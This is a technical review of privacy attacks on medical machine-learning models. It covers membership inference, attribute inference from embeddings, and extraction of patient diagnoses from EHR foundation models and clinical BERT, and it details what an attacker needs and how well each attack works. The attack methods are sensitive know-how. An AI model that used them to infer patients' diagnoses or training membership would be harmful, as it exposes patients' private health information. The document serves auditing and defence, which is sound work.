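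A more recent test gave a much weaker result. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, a model fine-tuned on MIMIC-IV data to answer questions about patients. They tested 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from its held-out evaluation data, using Llemr's error on each answer. The attack had an AUROC of 0.54 and found 1.46% of the training pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The AUROC was still 0.54 after they reworded the pairs with ChatGPT, which suggests that an attacker would not need the exact text, although there was little signal to lose. They trained no comparison models, so their result is better compared with the 0.66 for ClinicalBERT than with the 0.90, and a stronger attack might find more. The membership test by Tonekaboni and colleagues on an EHR foundation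 model, which also relied on the target's own probabilities, found no statistically significant difference.

These studies used different measures, but most of their results convert to a likelihood ratio. Dividing the share of training examples that an attack flags by the share of other examples that it flags shows how much a flag should change the attacker's mind:

| Attack | Ratio when the attack flags an example | A 1% chance of membership becomes |
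|---|---|---|
| Nemecek and colleagues, at 1% false alarms | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues, error alone, at 10% false alarms | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| Shokri and colleagues, a procedure with a PPV of 85% | 5.7 | 5% |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues, with the second model, at 10% false alarms | 7.9 | 7% |

None of these flags would convince an attacker who started from a low prior. But each row describes a whole group of examples, and an individual patient can be much more exposed than the group as a whole.

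### Average risk and individual risk

Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks that try to tell whether a person's record was used in training. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for any given person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but in a training set of 10,000 patients, the first attack reveals with certainty that ten patients' records were used, while the second does barely better than guessing for every patient.

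For this reason they recommend reporting how many members an attack finds when it is allowed almost no false alarms, for example one per thousand non-members. Even this figure is an average over members. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Aerni and colleagues, who found 4% of members on average at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, although the detection rate for single records could reach 99.9%.

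Knolle, Menten and colleagues made this comparison for patients in *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI* (*Nature*, June 2026), one of the first audits to do so. They attacked diagnostic models built on seven medical datasets, including one with 21,799 electrocardiograms (ECGs) and another with 377,110 chest X-rays. Only part of the data consists of electronic health records, and the rest is images and ECGs, so not all the findings are evidence about models trained on codes and notes.

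Knolle and colleagues measured the attack's success separately for each patient. As Knolle explains to Physics World, the attack compares the probability that the medical model gives for a patient's data with the probability from a model of his own that has not trained on it. To score one patient, they used an individual AUROC, which is the chance that a model trained with the patient's data scores it higher than a model trained without it. Jälkö and colleagues give the formula, which assumes that both groups of scores form bell curves:

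AUROC = Φ( (average with − average without) / √(spread with² + spread without²) )

Here Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. For the invented blood test, the distance is 1.5/√(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 2.1, which gives an AUROC of 0.98.

In the real datasets, the attack was almost perfectly successful on some patients even where its overall performance was hardly better than random guessing. Earlier studies that reported only averages may therefore have missed such patients. For example, the AUROC of 0.54 for Llemr, over 20,000 question-and-answer pairs, is consistent with nobody being exposed or with a few people being exposed almost completely.

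Larger models put more patients at high risk. Jagannatha and colleagues had found the same tendency in clinical language models, and Carlini and colleagues in image models. But the effect can be small. Mireshghallah and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.904 for a larger version of ClinicalBERT and 0.900 for the smaller one.

Knolle and colleagues also found that risk was higher in groups with few members in the training data, whether they defined the groups by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or how a scan was taken. Patients from minority groups were overrepresented among the 1% at greatest risk. Nature Asia's *Health sciences* (2026) explains that these patients' data are distinctive, which exposes them much as a rare disease does.

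An experiment by Carlini and colleagues supports that explanation. They added 1,000 unusual images to a training set of 50,000 and measured the gap between each one's "with" and "without" scores. Images from a slightly different source were easier to detect than ordinary ones, and deliberately mislabeled images were much easier still, since a model can predict a wrong label only by having trained on it. The medical counterpart would be a patient whose diagnosis doesn't fit the rest of the chart. Minority patients may therefore face a double disadvantage, because some medical models also make less accurate predictions for them, as Daniel Rückert, a senior author of the *Nature* study, notes in TUM's announcement.

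### Overstated and unstable results

Per-patient results depend on how researchers build the comparison models, and the usual method exaggerates the risk. Jälkö and colleagues point out that researchers generally draw every comparison model's training set from one fixed pool of records, often taking half of the pool each time. Any two sets share many records, so the models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh patients would. This makes both bell curves too narrow, so the gap between them looks more decisive than it is.

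When each training set is half of the pool, the measured variance (the square of the standard deviation) can be about half of its true value. If the spread of 0.5 in the blood-test example came from such a pool, the true spread could be up to about 0.71. At that spread, the patient's AUROC would fall from 0.98 to 0.93 and the likelihood ratio from 27 to about 5, so a prior of 1% would rise to only 5%. This correction is an upper limit because some of the spread comes from randomness in training, not from which records are in the set. The simple correction overshot on a census dataset for that reason.

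Jälkö and colleagues tested census data, pathology images and ordinary photographs, and did not re-examine the models in the *Nature* study. Applying the correction to that study would not remove its main finding, since a patient with a measured AUROC of 0.999 would still have one of about 0.986 after the full correction. The correction could, however, reduce the number of patients above any given risk threshold.

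Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, raise a different doubt. LiRA is Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack. Earlier tests mostly let the attacker choose the cut-off from the target model's scores on labelled members and non-members, which a real attacker doesn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez made the attacker choose it from the comparison models instead. They also assumed that only 1% or 10% of candidates were members, and used training methods that a competent developer would use anyway to prevent overfitting.

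On the same kind of small photographs that Carlini and colleagues used, with a 1% prior and a very strict cut-off, the attack had an average PPV of 95% against a conventionally trained model and found about 4% of the training images. Standard measures against overfitting lowered the PPV to 67% and the share found to 0.2%. When the developer also started from a model pretrained on other images, as is common in medicine because data are scarce, the figures fell to 49% and 0.08%. The experiments covered photographs, traffic signs and shopping records, so the size of the drop may differ for patient records.

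They then repeated the training 12 times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs typically agreed on about half of the images the attack flagged. Only 7.6% of the images flagged in at least one run were flagged in all 12. A record's vulnerability therefore depends partly on chance, and a hospital that releases one model can't be sure in advance whom it will expose. The ranking of records from most to least vulnerable was more stable than the list of those above the cut-off.

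This instability is consistent with the near-perfect detection of some patients in the *Nature* study, because an individual AUROC summarises many models. A patient with a score close to 1.0 would be detectable in almost any model trained the same way, while many others are detectable only in some. For those others, a single positive result is weak evidence that their record was used in training, and they could plausibly deny it.

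### What an attacker needs

TUM's announcement lists three requirements: access to the target model, the data point in question, and computers running models based on the same type of data.

An attacker usually needs to see the model's probabilities, because the likelihood-ratio test can't work from a diagnosis alone. Anyone who downloads published weights can compute them. A hospital makes the attack harder if it keeps its model on an internal network and shows doctors only the final prediction, but the attack may still be possible for someone who can send many queries.

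The second requirement limits the threat most. An attacker who already has a patient's complete chart learns little more from finding out that it was used in training. The attack is useful when the attacker's data reveal little on their own and the training set is selective, as with the blood test and the immunotherapy model. The same can be true of ECGs and X-rays. Such data might come from a cyberattack on a laboratory, or from an employer's or insurer's own medical examination. However, a new blood test taken for an insurer is not the one in the training set, and the attacker needs the same data point or one close enough that the model responds in the same way.

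The need for comparison data is less of an obstacle for an attacker. When Carlini and colleagues gave the attacker data from the same source as the target's training set, but with no overlap, the attack worked just as well. It was weaker with data from a different source, so someone who attacks a Munich hospital's model with Boston records would probably do worse than someone with records from another Munich hospital. Guessing the wrong model design mattered less, reducing the share of members found from 5% to 4% in one test.

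Shokri and colleagues also carried out the attack without any real data. They started from a random record, changed a few entries at a time and kept the changes that raised the target model's confidence, until they had enough artificial records to train comparison models. Against a model trained on shopping records, the attack reached 90% accuracy, compared with 94% when the attacker had real records. The method suits records made of yes-or-no entries, such as whether a patient has each of several hundred diagnoses. Shokri and colleagues warn that it may fail for inputs like high-resolution images, which have too many possibilities to search.

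The amount of computation an attack needs depends on the model. Carlini and colleagues could train one of their small image classifiers in six minutes, so training 256 of them would take about a day on one machine. Jagannatha and colleagues considered shadow models impractical for clinical language models because the computation grows with the number of weights. But Mireshghallah and colleagues got their AUROC of 0.90 with one comparison model that someone else had already trained and published, so the computation needed to train language models is not much protection.

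A membership test can also help an attacker who has no record to start with. If a language model generates thousands of passages about a patient, most may be invented, but the test can pick out those that probably came from the training data. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues describe membership inference as the basis of stronger extraction attacks. The test needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful here, because the attacker has to find a few real passages among a great many false ones.

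The hospital that trained a model is best equipped to attack it, because it has the records, knows which ones it used, and can train comparison models on the same computers. Knolle's team wants developers to test every patient's risk with this kind of attack before they release a model. A check that takes less computation might be the ratio of a model's error on new records to its error on training records, which closely tracked the attack's success in Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments. A small gap in accuracy between training and new records is less reassuring, because Carlini and colleagues found two models with identical gaps, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as the other.

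A hospital that has found its most exposed patients might want to remove their records and retrain the model. A list from one training run would miss many of these patients, so Jebreel and Sánchez suggest combining several runs or treating a larger share of the top-ranked records as vulnerable. Removal would also exclude many of the rare-disease and minority patients whose records are most needed for training. Differential privacy avoids the need to remove patients by limiting how much a patient's scores can differ between models trained with and without their record.

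## Do models trained on coded records reveal drug use, diagnoses or demographics?

An early attribute inference attack targeted patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose depends partly on genes. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) fitted a linear formula, not a neural network, to the records of 2,644 patients. It predicted dose from age, height, weight, race, other medicines and variants of two genes. The attacker has the formula and knows a patient's demographics and dose, but not the genes. The attacker tries each possible variant and picks the one whose predicted dose best fits the real dose, after allowing for how common each variant is. This identified the correct VKORC1 variant for up to 58% of patients, against 36% for always guessing the most common one. For CYP2C9, the other gene, it was no more accurate than guessing.

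Very little of that gain depended on the patient having been in the training data. When Fredrikson and colleagues ran the attack on 853 patients they had left out of the fitting, it was only 3 percentage points less accurate for VKORC1. They counted those 3 points as a leak about the training patients because a gap persisted when they split the data in 100 other ways. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2024) calls the difference negligible. It argues that a dataset can't leak private information about someone who isn't in it, so the attacker's accuracy on such people is the right baseline.

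*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) uses the same comparison as a definition. The attacker's advantage is the success rate on training patients minus the success rate on other people from the same population. For a linear model, and an attribute with two equally common values, it works out as:

advantage = Φ( d / 2s₁ ) − Φ( d / 2s₂ )

Here d is how much the attribute changes the prediction, s₁ is the model's typical error on training patients, and s₂ is its typical error on everyone else. As before, Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose a gene variant raises the weekly dose by 10 mg, and the typical error is 5 mg for training patients and 5.5 mg for others. The attacker guesses the variant correctly for about 84% of training patients and 82% of other people, an advantage of 2 percentage points. If the variant raised the dose by 50 mg, the attacker would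 be right about almost everybody and the advantage would be close to zero. An attack can therefore be very accurate while revealing almost nothing that depends on whose records were in the training data.

### Sex, age and race in hidden layers

Each layer of a deep network turns its input into a new list of numbers. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, call it "overlearning" when these numbers carry information that nobody trained the network to find. In one experiment, they trained a small network on the medical records of more than 55,000 patients, with each record reduced to 112 yes-or-no entries and age removed. The network predicted whether a patient's score on the Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death, was above zero. They then trained a second classifier to guess a patient's age from the network's last hidden layer. It chose the correct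 one of nine age bands 32.5% of the time, compared with 16% for always choosing the most common band.

A network can overlearn an attribute that doesn't vary in its training data. Song and Shmatikov trained another network to tell men from women using face photographs of people of a single race. A classifier could still use its hidden layer to distinguish four races nearly as well as when the training data included all four. The network had learned general facial features that were also useful for distinguishing race.

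Intensive-care data reveal much more than the 112 entries did. In *Learning and DiSentangling Patient Static Information from Time-series Electronic HEalth Record (STEER)*, Liao and Voldman (2023) trained networks to predict either death in hospital or an organ-failure score. They used measurements from 38,766 intensive-care cases in MIMIC-IV and left out every demographic field. A classifier using the networks' hidden layers predicted patients' sex with an AUROC of up to 0.85, age above the median of 67 with up to 0.87, self-reported race with up to 0.81, and severe liver disease with 0.94.

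These figures come from test patients whom the networks had not trained on, so they measure generalisation. Liao and Voldman trained a classifier directly on the original measurements, and it did slightly better, with 0.86 for sex, 0.88 for age and 0.83 for race, so the networks kept most of the information in the measurements and added none. When the researchers applied the same networks and classifiers, without further training, to another intensive-care database, eICU, the AUROC for the attributes they highlighted ranged from 0.65 to 0.89.

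Embeddings can also reveal diagnoses. In *Data Encoding For Healthcare Data Democratisation and Information Leakage Prevention*, Thakur, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added a single layer to networks trained on MIMIC-III to predict death, and used it to predict 25 disorders from the embedding. The average AUROC was about 0.7, roughly the same as for networks trained specifically to recognise those disorders. The disorders included chronic kidney disease and chronic disorders of blood fats, neither of which was much associated with death among those patients.

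Demographics unsurprisingly survive in the embedding, since they are reflected throughout a medical record. Men and women have different normal ranges for several blood tests, and many diseases become more common with age. *RIDDLE* (Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky, 2018) used deep networks to estimate missing race and ethnicity from patients' disease histories. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Deleting the race column therefore does not remove information about race from the rest of the data, or from what a model computes from it.

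This attack exposes anyone whose embedding the attacker has, whether or not that person's record was used in training. Suppose a hospital sends embeddings to an outside company, assuming that lists of numbers are anonymous. If the company has some labelled examples and can run the same model, it could sort those patients by sex, age, race and liver disease.

An attacker who has the model but no embeddings is in a weaker position, and how much the model helps depends on the attacker's other data. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* tested this with a network trained on 50,000 Texas hospital records. Attackers tried to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 in the training set, about 28% of whom were Hispanic. The white-box attack sets the ethnicity to Hispanic in records the attacker already has, runs them through the network, and finds the ten neurons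 that respond most strongly when the patient really is Hispanic. The activity of those neurons indicates how well "Hispanic" fits the rest of a record.

| Records the attacker already has | PPV without the model | PPV with the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 50% |

The figures for attacks that use the network's weights come from combining the ten neurons with ordinary statistical guessing. An attacker with 5,000 similar records gained almost nothing from the network. With only 50 records, statistical guessing alone was slightly worse than picking patients at random, but adding the network's weights doubled the PPV.

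### Six tests on EHRMamba2

An employer or insurer usually knows a person's age and sex, but not whether they have been treated for addiction or psychosis. Tonekaboni and colleagues examined whether an EHR foundation model reveals such diagnoses. They trained EHRMamba2 on MIMIC-IV. The model can both produce embeddings and generate the next codes in a patient's history. Four of their six tests check for training data in the model's responses, and the other two assess whether the responses put a patient at risk.

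In the trajectory test, the researchers prompted the model for each of 3,000 training patients with no information, the patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes. For each prompt, they generated hundreds of continuations and measured how far the next 100 codes were from the patient's real history. Their distance measure treats two drugs for the same illness as close and adds a penalty for each hour of difference in the codes' timing. The continuations were closer to the real history when the prompt contained more codes. But the closest matches were short histories made up mostly of common laboratory tests with normal results, which would be of little use to an attacker.

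The sensitivity test by Tonekaboni and colleagues covers three groups of diagnoses that could hurt a patient if revealed: infectious diseases such as HIV and hepatitis C, abuse of or dependence on alcohol and other drugs, and mental illnesses such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They removed any code directly related to the condition from the prompt, generated continuations, and flagged the patient if the sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

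| Group of diagnoses | Patients affected | AUROC, age only | AUROC, 50 codes | PPV of flags, 50 codes | Affected patients flagged, 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 5% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 41% | 2% |
| Substance abuse | 7% | 0.62 | 0.75 | 58% | 8% |
| Mental illness | 6% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 72% | 11% |

When the model had only a patient's age, it flagged nobody. With 50 codes, it correctly flagged 162 patients for substance abuse. The paper labels this number as all positive predictions, but it agrees with the positive predictive value and recall only if it counts just the correct ones. Together, these figures imply about 281 flags in total and about 1,900 patients with a substance-abuse diagnosis, more than nine in ten of whom the model missed. A flag still raises the probability that a patient has such a diagnosis from about 7% to 58%.

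Some of the flags had an obvious medical basis, such as the low CD8 count that led the model to predict HIV. Others worried the researchers. One prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was transferred to the emergency department and discharged soon after. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations, though the prompt didn't mention drinking.

To test whether such predictions came from memorising one patient, the researchers changed only the patient's age in the prompt. They expected a memorised prediction to collapse when a personal detail was wrong, and a prediction based on a medical pattern to change gradually. They first checked the method on a toy model built to produce a rare code whenever a sequence began with 0 and then 1. The model did so every time, but when they changed the 0 to any other digit, the rare code appeared in only about 2.5% of sequences.

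EHRMamba2 behaved differently from the toy model. The paper shows it correctly predicting hepatitis C for one patient and alcohol abuse for another. It made the same predictions at nearby ages, and alcohol abuse became less likely when the researchers made the patient much older, as general patterns would suggest. But the test is weaker on real records than on the toy model. A patient's other codes can be distinctive enough for the model to recognise the history even with the wrong age, in which case it would still predict a memorised diagnosis. A sudden change in the prediction isn't proof of memorisation either, since some diseases become much more or less common within a few years of age.

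In a probing test, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the sensitive diagnoses from the model's embeddings. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57 for every group of diagnoses and every prompt length, even when the classifier could learn from part of the training data.

This null result is hard to reconcile with the sensitivity test, in which the same model reached 0.75 for substance abuse from 50 codes. The model generated those continuations from its internal representations, so the representations must have contained some information about substance abuse. Diagnoses were also easy to recover from intensive-care networks, although those networks had detailed measurements as input rather than a few dozen codes. It seems more likely that the classifier missed the signal than that there was none. In many runs its F1 score was zero, meaning it correctly identified no affected patients.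 The researchers did show that this kind of classifier can work on another toy model with a planted memory, where it reached an AUROC of 0.93 when it had 20% of the data.

The researchers tested for membership by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the least likely tokens in the histories of training and test patients, using 1,024 tokens from each history. They found no significant difference. Unlike the likelihood-ratio test, their test did not use comparison models trained for each patient, so some patients could still have been detectable.

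Patients with rare conditions are easier to identify, so the researchers looked for diagnoses and procedures that occur only once in the training data and prompted the model with the patient's age and that code. Most of these prompts led to few sensitive predictions, but two diagnoses, dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode without psychotic symptoms, had high scores. However, an attacker who knows that a patient is dependent on sedatives already knows the patient has a substance-abuse diagnosis, so the prediction reveals little. Among patients aged 85 and over, who are about 5% of the dataset, the model flagged nobody and its AUROC was close to 0.5.

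### What the sensitivity test can prove

Tonekaboni and colleagues did not report the sensitivity test on held-out patients, so it cannot separate memorisation from generalisation. Any competent disease-prediction model would improve when the prompt contains more of the patient's history, as this one did when its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.75. Leakage from the warfarin formula looked alarming when compared with random guessing, but much less so when compared with results for patients outside the data, and the same could happen here. The researchers could have made this comparison, because they had a test cohort and used it for the probing and membership tests.

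The case of the 48-year-old does not settle whether the model's prediction came from the patient's own record. Doctors do consider alcohol when a middle-aged patient keeps falling over, so the prompt gave more of a clue than the researchers suggest. The 31% figure was also only just over their cut-off. Judging by the percentages in their results, they tested about 29,000 patients, so a few borderline cases are to be expected. A better check would be to prompt the model with the records of held-out patients of about that age who also had falls and a short stay in the emergency department. If it predicted alcohol abuse in about 31% of their continuations too, training on the original patient's record would have made no difference.

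For these prompts and diagnoses, the sensitivity test sets an upper limit on leakage from memorisation, because memorisation cannot account for more than the total success. At worst, the model exposed 8% of the patients with a substance-abuse diagnosis to an attacker who already had 50 of their codes. The test also produces a short list of patients for a closer check, perhaps by retraining the model without each one's record, and shows what an insurer could do with the model.

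### A comparison with held-out patients

Stibbe and colleagues trained a small autoregressive model, with 49.5 million weights, on the coded histories of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. They ran all their tests on both these patients and 28,560 held-out patients. They tested three versions of the model: one saved early in training, the one with the lowest error on held-out patients, and one saved at the end of the four-day training run.

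The reconstruction test used 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients whose histories had at least 500 tokens. The model was given up to 400 tokens of context and generated tokens 401 to 500, always choosing the most likely next token. For both groups, it got more tokens right when it had more context. The best and last versions of the model were 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate on training patients than on held-out patients, but only with at least 320 tokens of context. That is less than one extra correct token out of 100, for an attacker who already has most of the first 400.

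In the depression test described in section 1, the best version of the model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for training patients who had it and 16.8% for held-out patients who had it. The rate was 0.6 points higher for training patients in the early version and 1.5 points higher for held-out patients in the last version. All three differences are small enough to be chance. The uncertainty range for the best version runs from 2.6 points higher for held-out patients to 1.6 points higher for training patients, so the experiment rules out a large average leak but not a small one.

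The test was also hard for the model because the short prompts contained few medicines or other clues to the diagnosis. Stibbe and colleagues stopped each continuation after 1,000 new tokens, but about a third of the patients had their first depression code after position 1,000 in their history, so a model could have memorised some of those codes without reaching them. An attacker with more of a patient's record might do better, though longer prompts also contain more medical clues, which help the model predict the diagnosis for held-out patients too.

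### Random labels as a test of memory

The canary test from section 1 avoids the problem of medical clues. Stibbe and colleagues ran it on a second model with the same design, trained on the same patients with their random labels added. For each patient, they fed the model the history without its label and compared the scores it gave to A and B as the next token. The probability it gave to the patient's own label, out of the two, is:

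π = σ( score of own label − score of other label )

σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the own label scores 1.3 and the other 1.0, the difference is 0.3 and π is about 0.57, a faint preference for the right answer. The memorisation score is 2π − 1, here 0.15. It is 0 when the model has no preference, 1 when it is certain of the right label and −1 when it is certain of the wrong one.

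A model that has learned general medical patterns without memorising patients will still slightly favour A for some histories and B for others. Because the labels are random, its strong preferences should be correct about as often as they are wrong, so any excess of correct ones among the training patients is evidence of memorisation. Held-out patients also received random labels, which were not used in training, so their results provide a baseline for chance.

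In the best version of the model, the AUROC for recovering the labels was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for held-out patients. In the early version, it was 0.512 for training patients, so the model retained most of this information later in training. With more than 228,000 patients, an AUROC of 0.549 is far too large to be chance, but it is a weak signal for any one person. The model assigned a probability above 55% to the right label for 30,529 training patients and to the wrong label for 22,311. An attacker who used only these predictions would be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

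More reassuringly, only one of the 228,508 patients had a predicted probability above 75% for the right label, and one other had a predicted probability above 75% for the wrong label. So the average did not hide a few badly exposed patients here, although it did in some of the membership attacks in the previous section.

The deliberately overfitted model from section 1, which had an AUROC of 1.000 for its 1,000 training patients, gave the right label a probability above 75% for 979 of them. It also gave one label or the other a probability above 75% for 23,124 of the 28,560 held-out patients, and it was wrong about half of them. So an attacker who doesn't know whether a patient was in the training data can't take a confident prediction as a sign that the model has memorized that patient's label.

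### Why a remembered label is not a leaked diagnosis

Stibbe and colleagues added the letters A and B themselves, so the labels would be of no use to an attacker. They placed the label at the end of the history and tested recall using what came before it. An attacker copying this procedure would therefore need nearly the whole chart and would gain one bit of information.

The AUROC of 0.549 does not directly measure the risk for real diagnoses, which could be easier or harder to memorise than the random label. Each label occurs once in a history, whereas a chronic diagnosis such as depression can recur at every admission, giving the model many more chances to memorise it. But a model can predict much of a real history from medical patterns, and memorising codes it can already predict improves its predictions less. Diagnoses that don't fit the rest of the patient's history, like TB in someone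 with only knee pain, are the most like a random label, and disclosing them would most clearly be a leak.

The canary result comes from the second model, which has labels that the ordinary model lacks. The researchers compared the two on five prediction tasks, including death in hospital and readmission, and found an average AUROC of 0.817 without the labels and 0.815 with them. Adding the labels therefore seems to have changed the model very little, so the ordinary model probably memorised about as much.

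### Weighing the two studies

Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a model that reveals sensitive diagnoses when it gets enough of a patient's history. This is compatible with Stibbe and colleagues' finding of no extra disclosure for training patients. With 50 codes, a model can guess substance abuse far better than chance, and the second study suggests that it could do so about as well for patients it never trained on. The comparison is not exact, because the models, diagnoses and prompt lengths differ. Depression, at 12% of patients, is also more common than the conditions in the first study, so it remains open whether a rare and unexpected diagnosis would be more exposed.

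The sensitivity test with 50 codes has yet to be run on both training patients and matched held-out patients. Ronaghi and colleagues made a similar comparison for a model of clinical notes, discussed in the next section. Training models with and without individual patients' records would be better still, because both studies of coded records measured diagnoses mainly through group averages.

Present evidence suggests that models like these pose a privacy risk mostly because people can use them to infer information about anyone, and much less because they memorize information about their training patients. An attacker who knows only a patient's age learns almost nothing, but one with 50 codes can make a good guess about a few patients.

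### Larger and private models

Neither study's model is large by current standards, and it isn't clear whether the risk is higher or lower for models that hospitals train on their own records. CLMBR-T-Base has 141 million weights and was trained on the records of 2.57 million patients at Stanford Medicine, according to *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025). That is nearly three times as many weights as the model of Stibbe and colleagues but more than 11 times as many patients, so it has about 55 weights per patient, compared with about 217. If memorisation depends on the number of weights per patient, the Stanford model should memorise less, even though it is bigger.

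This is only a rough guide. Larger models were usually more exposed in the membership experiments of the previous section, but those experiments mostly varied model size and kept the data the same. Stibbe and colleagues say that, for coded records, the effect of model size, number of patients and length of training on memorisation still needs to be measured.

The number of patients may matter more than the size of the model. The overfitted model, trained on only 1,000 patients, memorised practically every label. The researchers forced this by training it far too long, and a careful developer would stop earlier. But a clinic that trains a model on a thousand patients with one rare disease is closer to that extreme than Stanford is, so a null result from 228,508 patients of a general hospital is weak evidence about the clinic's model.

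Outsiders can't tell whether a model trained on private records predicts better for its training patients than for others, because they don't know who was in the training data. A researcher with the weights of CLMBR-T-Base could measure how well it predicts addiction or HIV for new patients, but not whether it does better for the Stanford patients it was trained on. Only the organisation that trained a model can hold out some patients, compare the model's predictions for them with its predictions for training patients, and add canaries to a copy. Both teams have published their methods in enough detail for a hospital to run these tests before it releases a model.

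## Do language models trained on clinical notes repeat what the notes say about a patient?

Recent models sometimes repeat what their training notes say about a patient. In 2026 Ronaghi and colleagues prompted a model trained on family-practice notes with the details found on an appointment reminder. The model wrote out long passages from the patient's chart, in some cases including an HIV diagnosis or a past abortion. Researchers who tried to extract similar information from older models, mostly in 2021, recovered very little. Their work is still useful because it included comparisons that some later studies left out.

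### Names left in word embeddings

The earliest test was on word2vec and similar models, which can't write text. They give each word in a vocabulary one list of numbers, whatever sentence the word appears in, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. A hospital that publishes such a model releases only words and their numbers, which looks harmless.

Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings*, trained models of this kind on 400,000 notes that specialists had written to family doctors. Software that removes names always misses some, so they imitated it by deleting 99% of the patients' names and leaving 650. They assumed that an attacker had picked out the 1,054 separate first names and surnames from the word list and wanted to know which belonged together. When they paired the names whose numbers were closest,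 up to 411 of the first 600 pairs were real patients' names. (The names were stand-ins that the data's custodian had already substituted for the true ones.)

Linking a name to a diagnosis was harder. Abdalla and colleagues expected names to lie closer to the patient's own diagnoses than to other people's, but the names lay slightly farther away. An attacker could use this by guessing the farthest diagnosis first, but the best version of this method was right only 8% of the time. The researchers estimated that at most 0.15% of all patients could have their full name linked to a diagnosis, and they described the actual risk as small.

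### Asking BERT for a patient's conditions

By 2021 most medical language research used BERT, an encoder trained to fill in missing words and the basis of ClinicalBERT. Hospitals wanted to share versions trained on their own notes, but it was unclear whether that was safe. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested this on the MIMIC-III notes in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* The notes have placeholders instead of names, so the researchers gave each patient an invented name and inserted it wherever a placeholder stood. They then trained BERT further on the resulting notes, about 1.25 million from 27,906 patients.

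They then gave the model a sentence such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with" followed by a blank, and measured how well each of 6,841 diagnoses fitted the blank. The average patient had about 14 of these diagnoses. For each patient they calculated an AUROC, which here is the chance that a condition the patient has scores higher than one the patient doesn't have. The average across patients was 0.61.

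Lehman and colleagues did far better with a ranking that contained no information about any individual. They sorted the conditions by how many patients had them, used the same order for everyone, and got 0.93. Most of the 6,841 diagnoses are rare, so a list that runs from common to rare is mostly right about anyone in intensive care. An attacker would have learned more from a table of how common each condition was in the hospital than from the model.

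BERT may have memorized more about its patients than the low score indicates, because a diagnosis with a clumsy official description may fit the blank badly. To address this, Lehman and colleagues trained a classifier on BERT's embeddings to predict which conditions a patient had, once with the patient's name in the sentence and once with the condition alone. The AUROC was 0.92 with the name and 0.93 without it. The classifier had learned which conditions were common, and the name added nothing. When they trained a separate classifier for each condition, so that common conditions had no advantage, the AUROC stayed between 0.44 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

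Only about 10% of the notes in MIMIC-III contained the patient's first or last name, and only 0.3% of sentences contained a last name. The researchers therefore made the task easier by adding the patient's name to the start of every sentence before training, but the AUROC for filling the blank rose only from 0.614 to 0.616. They also trained a BERT model on artificial sentences that stated only a patient's name and one of their conditions. For conditions taken from the text of the notes, that model reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.93 for ranking conditions by frequency. For conditions that fewer than 50 patients had, it reached 0.57, compared with 0.79 for the frequency ranking, so even this model could not reliably recall which patients had which conditions.

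### Getting BERT to write

In 2020, researchers extracted the names, addresses and phone numbers of real people from GPT-2, an autoregressive model, by generating a large amount of text and searching it for memorised passages. BERT is not designed to generate text, but it can do so by starting with a row of blanks and repeatedly filling them in random order until they resemble a sentence. Lehman and colleagues generated 500,000 passages this way. Of the sentences that contained a patient's name, 23.5% also contained a condition that the patient had.

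That figure needs to be compared with how often the conditions were wrong. Vakili and Dalianis (2021), in *Are Clinical BERT Models Privacy Preserving?*, suspected that the original passages were too garbled for a fair test, so they generated better text from the same BERT model by letting it choose from a much wider range of words and refining each passage for longer. The results were closer to real notes on most measures of style. Between 24% and 26% of sentences with a patient's name now contained a condition that the patient had, but 28% to 29% contained one that the patient did not have, so an attacker reading them would be misled more often than informed.

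Many of the correct matches also revealed nothing useful. Most of the conditions found were among the ten most common, which included "pain" and "edema" (swelling). About a tenth of the sentences counted as naming a patient because they contained the word "Max". Vakili and Dalianis still found passages that the model had probably memorised, including one that paired a surname with jerking muscles, so they called the risk small but not zero.

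In *KART*, Nakamura, Hanaoka and colleagues (2021) measured how often BERT matches patients to the right diseases without having seen their names. They trained two BERT models from scratch on the same 100,000 MIMIC-III records, with invented names in one copy and none in the other. They then prompted both models with patients' names and checked the diseases in the output against the records. The model trained with names was right for 3.50% of the name-disease pairs it produced, and the model trained without them was right for 3.14%. At most about a tenth of the first model's correct answers therefore came from the names in its training data. The rest were guesses of common diseases that were correct by chance.

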